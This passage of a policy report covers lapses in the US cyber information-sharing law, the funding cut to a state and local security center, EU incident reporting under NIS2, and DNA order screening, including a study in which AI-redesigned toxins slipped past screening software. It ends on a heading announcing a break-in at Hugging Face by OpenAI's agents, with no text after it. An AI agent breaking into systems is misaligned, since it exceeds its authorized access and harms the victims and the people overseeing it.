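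There is less evidence that participants used what they received. The Homeland Security inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all of them private organizations. Those interviewed found the exchange useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. The exchange cost about $1 million a month to operate, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

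The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), which runs the center for states and localities, reviewed its data sources in 2024 and removed several, including some federal ones. Its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* says that the federal sources had supplied over 35 percent of the data, but that less than 2 percent of it was "unique and shareable". CIS wrote this to reassure members that losing federal support had done little harm, so it had a reason to play down the federal data. The 2 percent figure also doesn't distinguish duplicates from data that CIS could not pass on. Duplicates can still be useful, since a second report of the same address makes a false alarm less likely.

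### Two lapses and a December deadline

The Act lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times, which cites CISA's guidance. Each lapse ended with a short extension, the second running through September 30, 2026. Congress prevented a third lapse by extending the Act in a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. As of late November 2026, the Act was due to expire on December 11.

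A longer renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act and wants any renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that has the same initials, whose contacts with social media companies had angered him. The House put an extension through 2035 into its annual defense bill, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains that the Senate failed to open debate on its own defense bill in July. One committee chairman has been able to keep legal protection temporary for thousands of organizations that decide for themselves what to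 share.

Supporters of the Act expected serious damage if it expired. The Congressional Research Service warned that the market for some security services might collapse, and 35 business associations wrote in November 2026 that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more.

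Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had little reason to understate the harm. But his impression covers only two short lapses, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to act. Information shared before a lapse also kept its protection. The inspector general's counts stop at 2024, so they do not show whether the volume fell. The lapses are good evidence that established partners will keep sharing for some weeks without the Act, but weak evidence of what would happen if it expired permanently.

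### What happened to the center for states and localities

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves states, counties, cities, school districts and other public bodies. Federal support began in 2005 and allowed it to provide free services such as a security operations center, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026). In 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership supporting it. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* says that CIS temporarily covered the lost services from March 6 and that the last federal funding ended on September 30. After that, members had to pay.

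Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026, using CIS's own counts, that membership had fallen by about 70 percent, from 18,574 organizations to 5,618. All 56 states and territories had belonged, and 23 remained. CIS's president, John Gilligan, called it a "huge success" to have kept almost half of the state members, but the actual share was 21 of 50, or 42 percent. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it judged membership not worth the price.

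More than half of the remaining MS-ISAC members belonged because their state paid for them. Fifteen states had bought membership for all their local governments, up from eleven in February, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026). These purchases are an example of the nesting Elinor Ostrom described, and they spare small towns a fee they might not pay on their own. Small towns in other states depend on discounts. CIS subsidized 254 of its 1,592 members with annual budgets under $25 million.

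Much of the center's technical work continued. The center still received data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, with only slight declines, partly because members had bought most of the equipment themselves. According to CIS, the federal government had paid for only about 200 of the network sensors.

CIS also cut staff, automated some of their work and replaced its personal welcome for new members with a self-guided tour. Gilligan said the threat information was as good as before, but CIS sells memberships, and no outside evaluation supports the claim. The membership figures are more credible because they are unlikely to attract members. But CIS has an interest in showing Congress what the cut did, and Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to restore the money.

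The thousands of local governments that left the center lost its alerts and its help with incidents. Their insurance may cost more, because insurers consider ISAC membership. The center may no longer hear from them when they are attacked, so a county that stayed could miss an early warning from a neighbor that left. Some effects may have been delayed, because thousands of localities had neither canceled nor paid, and CIS began removing them only in spring 2026. Warnings about more disruption at hospitals, courts and water systems are still predictions, some from people who want the funding restored.

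Federal money may return to the center through its members. CIS has since announced that state and local governments can spend a federal cybersecurity grant on membership (Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*). These governments would then decide whether the center is worth paying for.

### Fewer people at the federal agency

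When CISA ended its support for the MS-ISAC, it said it would give local governments direct access to its own resources and expertise, Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported. It had far fewer people to do this, since roughly 1,000 employees had left in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending out fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money. CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that it regularly gives state and local partners timely threat information.

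CIS says that most of the threat information CISA sent to states and localities came from the MS-ISAC's data, and that requests to work on joint products almost stopped in early 2025. CIS benefits from looking indispensable, and CISA's account may differ. But if the claim is even partly right, CISA cut ties with a main source of its warnings just as it promised to replace the MS-ISAC.

On November 25, 2026, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire more than 400 others, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Figures cited at a congressional hearing six days earlier showed that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, so 400 more would still leave it several hundred short. The administration wants CISA to concentrate on federal networks and critical infrastructure, so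 a small town's schools and libraries may get little help from the new staff.

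## The European Union's layered system for cyber incidents

Under the 2015 sharing law, an American company may keep an attack to itself, but a hospital in the European Union must report a serious attack to its national authorities within 24 hours. This duty comes from NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of network and information systems. It covers organizations in 18 critical sectors, including health, energy, transport and the public sector, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes four states to court over cybersecurity law failures*. Because a directive binds governments, each of the 27 member states has to write it into its own law and enforce it on organizations in its territory.

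### Who can give orders

European response teams tried running a central office in the 1990s, but it closed after about two years because they disagreed about what it should do. In the present system, national bodies handle incidents and are connected through two networks. The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) describes their roles.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it does in an incident | Whom it can order |
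|---|---|---|---|
| National response teams and crisis authorities | Each government appoints its own | Receive reports, help victims and lead the national response | Organizations in their own country that NIS2 covers |
| CSIRTs network | The national response teams and CERT-EU | Exchanges technical information | Nobody |
| EU-CyCLONe, the crisis liaison network | National crisis authorities, and the Commission in the most serious cases | Assesses the wider impact and briefs politicians | Nobody |
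| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Its own staff | Serves as secretariat to both networks and receives reports of cross-border incidents | Nobody |
| CERT-EU | Its own staff | Coordinates the response when attackers hit the EU's own institutions | Nobody, though it can propose guidelines for those institutions |
| European Commission | The EU's executive | Connects the cyber response with other crisis measures | Nobody during an incident, though it can sue a government that fails to adopt the law |

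The Council, where ministers from the national governments meet, coordinates the political response, including any diplomatic measures against a foreign state. Its blueprint is a recommendation, so a government that ignores it breaks no law, although many of the tasks it lists come from binding laws such as NIS2. Each network decides whether an incident is serious enough to activate, and neither can activate the other.

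EU-CyCLONe began informally in 2020, and NIS2 later gave it a legal basis, as ENISA's *Best Practices for Cyber Crisis Management* (2024) explains.

### An attack that reaches two countries

Suppose attackers discover an unknown flaw in a Finnish company's remote-access software and use it to break into a Belgian hospital group and a Croatian electricity company.

1. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the hospital's staff find that they cannot open patient records. They have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send an early warning to the Belgian response team.
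2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the discovery, the hospital owes a fuller notification. It gives a first assessment of the damage and any technical traces of the attackers.
3. The Croatian company notices its own intruders at noon on Tuesday. Its deadlines are therefore noon on Wednesday and noon on Friday, and it reports to the Croatian team.
4. On Tuesday evening the Finnish manufacturer learns that attackers are using the flaw. Under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, it must warn its own national team and ENISA within 24 hours and send details within 72.
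5. The Belgian and Croatian teams compare traces through the CSIRTs network and see that the attacks are related. The network advises EU-CyCLONe that this may be a "large-scale" incident, one that exceeds a single country's capacity or significantly affects at least two countries.
6. EU-CyCLONe assesses the effect on hospitals and power supplies, suggests ways to limit it and briefs the Council.
7. Belgium asks for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of outside responders. They should start work within 24 hours of the request.
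8. If the attack becomes a threat to public safety in several countries, the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency can activate the EU's general crisis procedure and call meetings to coordinate the response.

About a month later, the hospital and the electricity company must each submit a final report on the cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border effects. The manufacturer must submit its final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

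A hospital in trouble has good reason to call for help before these deadlines. But if the Belgian authorities waited for the fuller notification before asking the reserve for help, outside responders might not start until Friday morning, four days after the discovery.

Duties between governments are looser than those on companies. Under NIS2, national authorities must inform other affected countries "where appropriate", and the blueprint encourages them to share news of significant incidents within the networks. The Croatian team therefore relies partly on the Belgian team to judge whether the attack matters abroad.

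### Which events an organization must report

In *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*, Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025) read the new laws and related policy documents and found that the laws substantially increase mandatory reporting, though only for more serious events.

| Event | Meaning | Who reports it | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An event that could have compromised data or services, but that somebody prevented | Operators and manufacturers | Voluntary |
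| Incident | An event that compromised data or services | Operators and manufacturers | Voluntary |
| Severe incident | Harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect data or services, or lets malicious code run | Manufacturers | Mandatory under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Significant incident | Causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Operators in the 18 sectors | Mandatory under NIS2 |
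| Large-scale incident | Exceeds one country's capacity or significantly affects at least two | Operators in the 18 sectors | Mandatory, because it is also a significant incident |

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to almost all information technology products. Its reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *CIRCIA's Final Rule Keeps Slipping. Here's How to Prepare Without It*. The duty also covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

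Compulsory reporting reduces free-riding, because a company that stays silent now risks a fine. But the fine also encourages unnecessary reports. If the authorities discover one in ten unreported incidents and fine the company 100 units each time, silence about a reportable incident costs 10 units on average. If a short early warning costs 1 unit, the company saves money on average by sending one whenever it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the incident must be reported. Many borderline reports would then be unnecessary. The legal definitions make this more likely, because they include incidents that "could" cause serious harm, and Ruohonen and colleagues found no guidance on how to judge this. They warn that organizations may report "eagerly and possibly incautiously".

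They consider it sensible to keep the reporting of near misses voluntary, because monitoring systems produce so many alerts. But a blocked attack can be a valuable warning, since the attackers may try the same method on another hospital. Because reporting is voluntary, Europe still relies on goodwill to learn of near misses, as the United States does.

Several laws can also apply to one attack. In the example, three organizations owe three reports each, so the authorities receive nine reports about a single flaw. If the attackers copied patient records, the hospital must also notify the data protection authority. Other hospitals that use the same software need a warning too. Ruohonen and colleagues point out that after a manufacturer reports, either the national team or ENISA should presumably inform the product's users, but it's unclear how this will work.

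On January 20, 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 that would make the rules clearer and easier for companies to follow. They were still a proposal in July, when the law firm Hunton described them in *European Commission Refers Four Member States to CJEU Over NIS2 Transposition Delays* (2026).

### Who decides that there is a crisis

Ruohonen and colleagues could not establish from the documents who would do the technical analysis on which a political decision depends. The documents mention the Commission, ENISA, both networks, Europol, CERT-EU, and the EU's diplomatic service, intelligence bodies and satellite bodies. Preparations and meetings follow the decision, and these could further delay the start of any EU-level coordination.

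They wrote before the Council adopted the final blueprint in June 2025, which answers part of the question. The CSIRTs network now has the job of advising EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may be large-scale. The blueprint also distinguishes a large-scale incident from a crisis, which begins when the incident keeps the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously threatens public safety in several countries.

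No agreed measure shows when an incident has crossed that threshold. ENISA wrote in 2024 that the decision is mainly political and depends on how much risk a country will tolerate. The blueprint gives EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale, so for now two governments may rate the same attack differently.

The system has also not been tested by a real large-scale incident. Ruohonen and colleagues knew of none that had been publicly disclosed. The WannaCry worm, which struck organizations in Spain, Germany and France in 2017, would probably have met the definition, but it came before the law.

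In 2023, attackers broke into more than 20 Danish energy companies through a flaw in their firewalls. The companies had not installed an available update. SektorCERT, a nonprofit response team formed by Danish operators of critical infrastructure, investigated the attack, and the national team raised the threat level for the energy sector. The attack did not count as large-scale, and Denmark handled it without needing the EU. This response by an industry body and a national one fits Elinor Ostrom's principle of nesting.

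Ruohonen and colleagues add that the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on automatic security updates would have prevented the attack. That is plausible, but a power network operator may turn off automatic updates because a firewall that restarts at the wrong moment can interrupt its work.

### How polycentric the rules are

In *Analysis of Institutional Design of European Union Cyber Incident and Crisis Management*, Kianpour and Frantz (2025) tested whether the EU's rules describe a polycentric system. They coded four key policies with Institutional Grammar 2.0, a method that grew out of work by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. It breaks each rule into parts, such as who must act, whether the action is a duty or only a permission, the action itself, the conditions under which it applies and, in some rules, a penalty. For example, a rule could be coded as "an operator (who) must (duty) notify its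 national team (action) within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident (condition)".

A coded rule that connects two bodies can then be treated as a link in a network. Kianpour and Frantz analyzed these links to see whether they were spread out or ran mostly through a few bodies. They concluded that the EU has a polycentric model that tends toward centralization, especially in the roles of the member states and ENISA.

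Centralization in the member states has different consequences from centralization in ENISA. The member states are 27 separate governments, so rules that give them most of the work still leave authority divided. A network analysis can make them look like a single center if it codes "Member States" as one actor. ENISA is one body. It serves as the secretariat for both networks, receives reports of cross-border incidents and exploited flaws, and runs the European vulnerability database. A policy brief from Interface, a European research institute, reports that ENISA's tasks keep expanding while member states differ in how mature their cybersecurity is. If ENISA failed, each country would still have its own response team, but the teams would lose much of what connects them.

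Sukma's study of the Japanese, Singaporean and Australian strategies found no passages on overlapping jurisdictions or decentralized decisions. Part of the contrast with the EU may come from the type of document, because a law has to state who reports to whom, while a strategy can leave this out. Neither study observed an actual incident, and Kianpour and Frantz describe the flexibility and resilience of the EU's arrangement as theoretical.

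### Three kinds of national center

EU rules give governments considerable freedom in how they organize the national layer. In *National cyber crisis management*, Boeke compared the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Denmark and found three models.

In the Netherlands, the participants governed the network together. The national cybersecurity center worked with companies as an equal and relied on trust. An advisory council had seven seats for public bodies, seven for private ones and four for scientists. *First Responder or Last Resort?* (Boeke, 2016) linked this arrangement to the country's tradition of consensus and its historical wariness of central authority. The partnership was effective, but expertise was scattered across several ministries and organizations.

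The Czech Republic and Estonia each had a separate administrative body to run the network. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Cyber governance and crisis management*, their national centers also enforced government rules with fines.

Denmark's lead agency was a center within the foreign intelligence service, and a single unit combined the government and military response teams. The main advantage of centralizing is that everyone knows whom to call in a crisis.

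However, putting the center inside an intelligence service creates a conflict of interest. Boeke points out that a company usually wants its systems working again quickly, the police want to preserve evidence, and an intelligence agency may prefer to leave the intruders in place and watch them. A hospital may hesitate to call the center if it suspects the center wants to watch the intruders.

Boeke used public documents and anonymous interviews with officials, some of whom also checked the country chapters for factual errors. These sources are good evidence of how the arrangements were supposed to work, but they don't show which model stopped more attacks. The comparison is also about a decade old, and countries keep changing their arrangements. Denmark had already moved responsibility for cybersecurity to its defense ministry, and Estonia had moved it out of its defense ministry.

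NIS2 moves all of them toward the Czech and Estonian model in one respect, by requiring every country to have authorities that can enforce the rules. The Dutch have also continued to build their network. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands establishes cyber resilience network to strengthen public private digital defence* describes a plan to connect more than 1,152 organizations for training, threat intelligence and joint responses to incidents.

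### Governments that missed the deadline

Member states had until October 17, 2024, to write NIS2 into national law, and few did so in time. The Commission sent letters of formal notice that November. On May 7, 2025, it sent a second, more serious warning to 19 of the 27 countries, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025). On July 8, 2026, it took four of them, Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands, to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They were more than 20 months late by then, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

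The Commission asked the Court to impose a lump sum on each country and a daily penalty until it complies. Only the Court can impose these fines. In late August, *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) still described the sanctions as pending, so Ireland had not yet had to pay.

This procedure resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, since it starts with a letter and ends with a fine that grows every day. It suits governments because they remain members of the EU and have a reputation to protect there. The drop from 19 countries to four may be a sign that the procedure works, but many governments were probably preparing their laws anyway.

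The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until a country passes its own law, its authorities generally cannot fine a company for breaking the new rules, though older rules may still apply. Attackers can choose targets in countries that have not passed the law, and an intruder who breaks into a French supplier may reach its customers in Belgium.

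### What binding law adds, and what it costs

A law can fill gaps that voluntary networks leave. Before proposing NIS2, the Commission found in a review that member states shared information case by case and lacked a joint picture of threats. The directive requires every country to have a response team and a crisis authority, whereas teams join FIRST on their own initiative. NIS2 also lets national authorities penalize an organization that hides a serious attack, which FIRST cannot do.

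Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, mapped 55 ways the EU puts the United Nations' voluntary norms for cyberspace into practice. He judged the EU's efforts strongest where laws define duties and give someone the power to enforce them. But he studied EU-level measures, not national ones, so his finding concerns the design of the rules more than their results. Ruohonen and colleagues cite research arguing that reporting duties do little to improve organizations' own security.

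Binding law is therefore a good way to get incidents reported and national teams set up, but a poor way to reduce delays. The Commission brought its first court cases over NIS2 nearly four years after the directive was adopted, and the duty to report adds paperwork in the first hours of an attack, when the victim's technicians are busiest. The exchange between the Belgian and Croatian teams would still depend largely on people who know and trust one another.

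A delay of a few hours in one country's report may be acceptable if others can already defend themselves, but the law cannot control how quickly attackers act. The law's reach also ends at the EU's borders, so if the intruders had rented their server in South Korea, the Belgian team would have had to ask its Korean counterpart for help, as the Ghanaian team did.

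## Screening of DNA orders by synthesis companies

Defense against the misuse of biology depends more on prevention than cyberdefense does, because a hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Companies that make DNA to order can help keep dangerous material out of the wrong hands. A customer sends them a genetic sequence as a text file and receives the physical DNA by mail. Many of these companies check their orders, although few laws require it.

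### Why DNA orders are a checkpoint

Almost every way to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the American think tank IFP. In 2002, microbiologists built poliovirus from scratch with about $300,000 worth of material, which would now cost less than $1,000.

The essay compares more than 200 possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and finds DNA orders the most promising. An order for pipettes shows only who the buyer is, while an order for DNA also shows what the buyer wants to make. Long pieces of DNA are also hard to produce accurately, so only about 200 companies sell them. About 33 percent of these companies are in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union.

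Staff at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects, wrote the essay, so they have a stake in this ranking. But Bostrom had similar reasons for preferring a few closely monitored DNA suppliers to the open sale of synthesis machines. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, are already on sale, though few laboratories have one.

### What the consortium's members promise

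In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, an American engineering biology association. Members promise to check sequences and customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant regulations.

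Suppose a vaccine researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The company's software compares the gene, and the protein it would produce, with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with public databanks. The order matches, so staff confirm the researcher's identity, employer and purpose before making the DNA. If the same order came from someone who could not name a laboratory or a reason, the company would refuse it and keep a record.

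The hardest part is deciding what counts as dangerous. Rogue Scholar's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, reports that in the consortium's analysis of its test sequences, experts agreed on about 76 percent and actively disputed 5 percent, while the rest were too poorly studied to classify. Flagging every doubtful sequence annoys legitimate customers, but a company that flags too few could be penalized if a government later disagrees. Companies therefore have a reason to oppose strict enforcement until they have a clear list of what to flag.

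A separate industry body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, is writing that list. It has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences and published its first standards precise enough to enforce in September 2025.

Monitoring of IGSC members is weak. When a company joins, it must show that it can screen orders, but nobody has to test it again. FIRST has the same gap because it inspects teams mainly at entry. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the IGSC arrangement "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

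### How a careless seller wins

Screening costs a company money and protects mostly other people. IFP cites a study in which having a person check a customer cost an average of $14.04. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210. If a company earns a 10 percent profit on a $140 order, checking a new customer by hand would use up the whole $14 profit on the first order. A competitor that skips the check keeps the $14 and can also sell to customers the careful company rejected.

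A company that screens DNA orders carelessly has little reason to fear the consequences. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and without good records investigators would have trouble tracing misused DNA to its manufacturer. If a pandemic resulted, the company would suffer only a tiny part of the harm.

Cheaper checks would reduce the problem. In the same study, AI-assisted review cost $1.18 per customer, or about 8 percent of the profit on the $140 order, and was at least as accurate as the human reviewer. Free software can already compare sequences, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip checking orders. But even a small cost puts a company that screens at a disadvantage against a competitor that doesn't.

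### How much of the market screens

When the consortium formed, the biotechnology magazine GEN reported that its five founding companies made 80 percent of all synthesized genes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit, later put the members' share of global capacity at about 80 percent, which leaves about a fifth outside the consortium.

The gap looks much wider when measured by number of companies. The consortium's 23 members in 2022 would be about one in nine of the roughly 200 companies that IFP counted in 2026. Some nonmembers also screen, so the share of companies that screen is higher than this, but it is unknown. The number of companies matters more here than their share of production because an attacker needs only one willing seller.

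A 2025 study suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though experts disputed its methods. IFP reports that several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, support the broad conclusion that screening is inadequate. IFP's writers worked on one of these studies and reviewed two others, from 2023 and 2024. They also had a fragment of the Ebola virus's genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions.

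The unpublished studies are weak evidence for outsiders, who can't see how many companies failed or how serious the failures were. The secrecy has a purpose, since attackers could use a list of companies that failed to decide where to order.

### Whether one careless seller defeats the rest

Gammack believes that one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work, which would make screening a weakest-link good. IFP disagrees. It worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model in which an attacker may give up before ordering, get caught after a refusal, or try again elsewhere. In the model, screening by only a few companies achieves almost nothing, but its value rises quickly once more than 50 or 60 percent of companies screen. IFP's target is 80 percent.

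In a simplified example with invented numbers, an attacker picks companies at random, and those that screen catch nine in ten dangerous orders. After each refusal, there is a 50 percent chance that the police catch him or he gives up. Otherwise he tries again.

| Companies that screen | Attacker's chance of eventually getting the DNA |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 90 percent |
| 50 percent | 71 percent |
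| 80 percent | 44 percent |
| 100 percent | 18 percent |

An attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed at any level of coverage in the table if nobody followed up on his refused orders, so reporting those orders to the police is as important as refusing them. He would also succeed if he knew which companies did not screen, which is why IFP opposes publishing lists of companies that do.

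IFP compares screening to LoJack, the hidden car transmitter that Coyne and Goodman also discuss. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. The comparison makes partial screening look better than it is, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Since no such attack is known, there are no data on how real attackers would respond to a refusal.

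### The Microsoft-led study of AI and screening software

Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues tested the software with AI-redesigned versions of a known toxin. Nearly all of these versions passed screening at four synthesis companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A White House biosecurity official advised the researchers not to circulate their paper.

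Horvitz then coordinated a larger group that included people from the defense contractor Raytheon BBN and from IBBIS, an international biosecurity nonprofit. The group published its results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). In the wider test, thousands of redesigned sequences escaped detection.

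Like response teams handling a software flaw, the group told the people who could fix the weakness before telling the public. Makers of screening software updated their products, and synthesis companies around the world received the fix before the paper came out on October 2, 2025, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported.

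The two results are not directly comparable, because the first trial was small and the 97 percent covers only the sequences that the researchers ranked as most dangerous. The sequences were also computer predictions, and nobody knows whether the proteins would have been toxic. IFP notes that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. The study is therefore better evidence that the software had a weakness than that attackers could have used it.

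The researchers also had to decide who could see their data, because the material others need to check the result could also help an attacker. They sorted the data and code by how hazardous they were. Other researchers can apply to IBBIS, an independent nonprofit, which reviews who they are and why they want access. IBBIS controls access, rather than Microsoft or the journal.

No authority ordered this coordination. It succeeded because a few software makers supply many synthesis companies and wanted their products to work. It could not help with companies that do not screen orders, and it took about two years from the first trial to publication.

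### The American rules

The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made it a condition of federal life science grants that scientists buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they followed its screening rules. A company that stopped following them had 72 hours to tell its federally funded customers and the agencies, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). But the framework relied on the companies' own declarations, and later tests found that some companies that claimed to screen did so inadequately.

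On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a revised or new framework for screening DNA orders within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the White House asking whether one existed (Ossoff (2026)). Companies were meanwhile preparing for a stricter standard, due on October 13, 2026, that would cover sequences with dangerous functions, not only those that resemble entries on a list. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the promised guidance (Ram (2026), *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

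The White House released the replacement on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main provisions:

- Recipients of federal life science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified.
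- Suppliers must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized, apart from limited offline use.
- NIST will test the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives the university a reason to monitor its laboratories.

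The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them does not have to screen orders. A later president can also rewrite the policy. Certification may create another problem. Grant recipients have to know which suppliers qualify, and a public list would remove some of the uncertainty that IFP wants attackers to face.

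### Bills in Congress and rules in Europe

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening beyond federally funded research. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the House bill as narrower than the Senate bill, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar sponsored. NTI wants Congress to combine them early in 2027 into one law covering every company that sells to American or foreign customers. Neither bill had passed by mid-November 2026.

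The bills have support from companies they would regulate. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Manufacturers that already screen would benefit because their competitors would have to pay for screening too. AI companies also gain if another industry is responsible for the last safeguard against misuse of their models.

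The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 included a legal duty to screen DNA orders. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated the proposed regulation in June 2026. The only position they agreed on that day was for an accompanying directive about other matters, so the screening duty was still far from becoming law.

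Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering a legal duty to screen, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. That figure depends on the likelihood of a pandemic from synthetic DNA, which nobody can measure well. New Zealand has introduced legislation.

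### A voluntary club and a legal duty

| | Consortium | US policy of 2026 | NTI's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Member companies | NIST | Commerce Department |
| Who checks | The consortium, on entry | NIST | NIST |
| Penalty for a breach | None that stops a company from selling DNA | Buyers can lose federal funding | Set by Congress |
| Who escapes | Companies that don't join | Privately funded buyers and their suppliers | Companies abroad that don't sell to Americans |

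The consortium's main advantage is that its members in the United States, Europe, Britain and China can cooperate across borders without a treaty. Its weakness is that the companies least interested in safety are the least likely to join.

A law can require synthesis companies to screen orders, but only within its own territory. China has about a third of the world's suppliers, so a strict American law could send some customers there. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, add that many suppliers in poorer countries are under no mandate to screen. However, foreign suppliers may follow a country's rules to gain access to a large market. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening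 at an inflection point*, expects such incentives to spread screening without a treaty.

American enforcement would depend heavily on NIST, which would keep the list of dangerous sequences, verify the software and test the suppliers. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST fell behind, as it has with the National Vulnerability Database, approved software could miss new threats while companies still met every legal requirement.

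Beal and Alexanian propose combining the two approaches. Industry bodies would first agree on which sequences are clearly dangerous, independent testers would check companies against that standard, and governments would then enforce it, including on companies that refuse to take part. The companies would keep the technical knowledge up to date. Voluntary independent testing began in October 2025.

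The bodies in this plan are less independent than they look. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on DNA synthesis security full time. Alexanian helped write both the enforcement proposal and the Science study, and she worked at IBBIS, which developed a free screening tool. In November 2026 she took over the DNA security program at Sentinel Bio, which funds much of the field. This overlap speeds cooperation, but people who know one another may overlook the same problems.

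Technical change could also make the rules outdated. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that checking only gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard, and that AI may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough. NTI wants binding rules that the Commerce Department reviews every two years, while the new American policy requires a review only every four.

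## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

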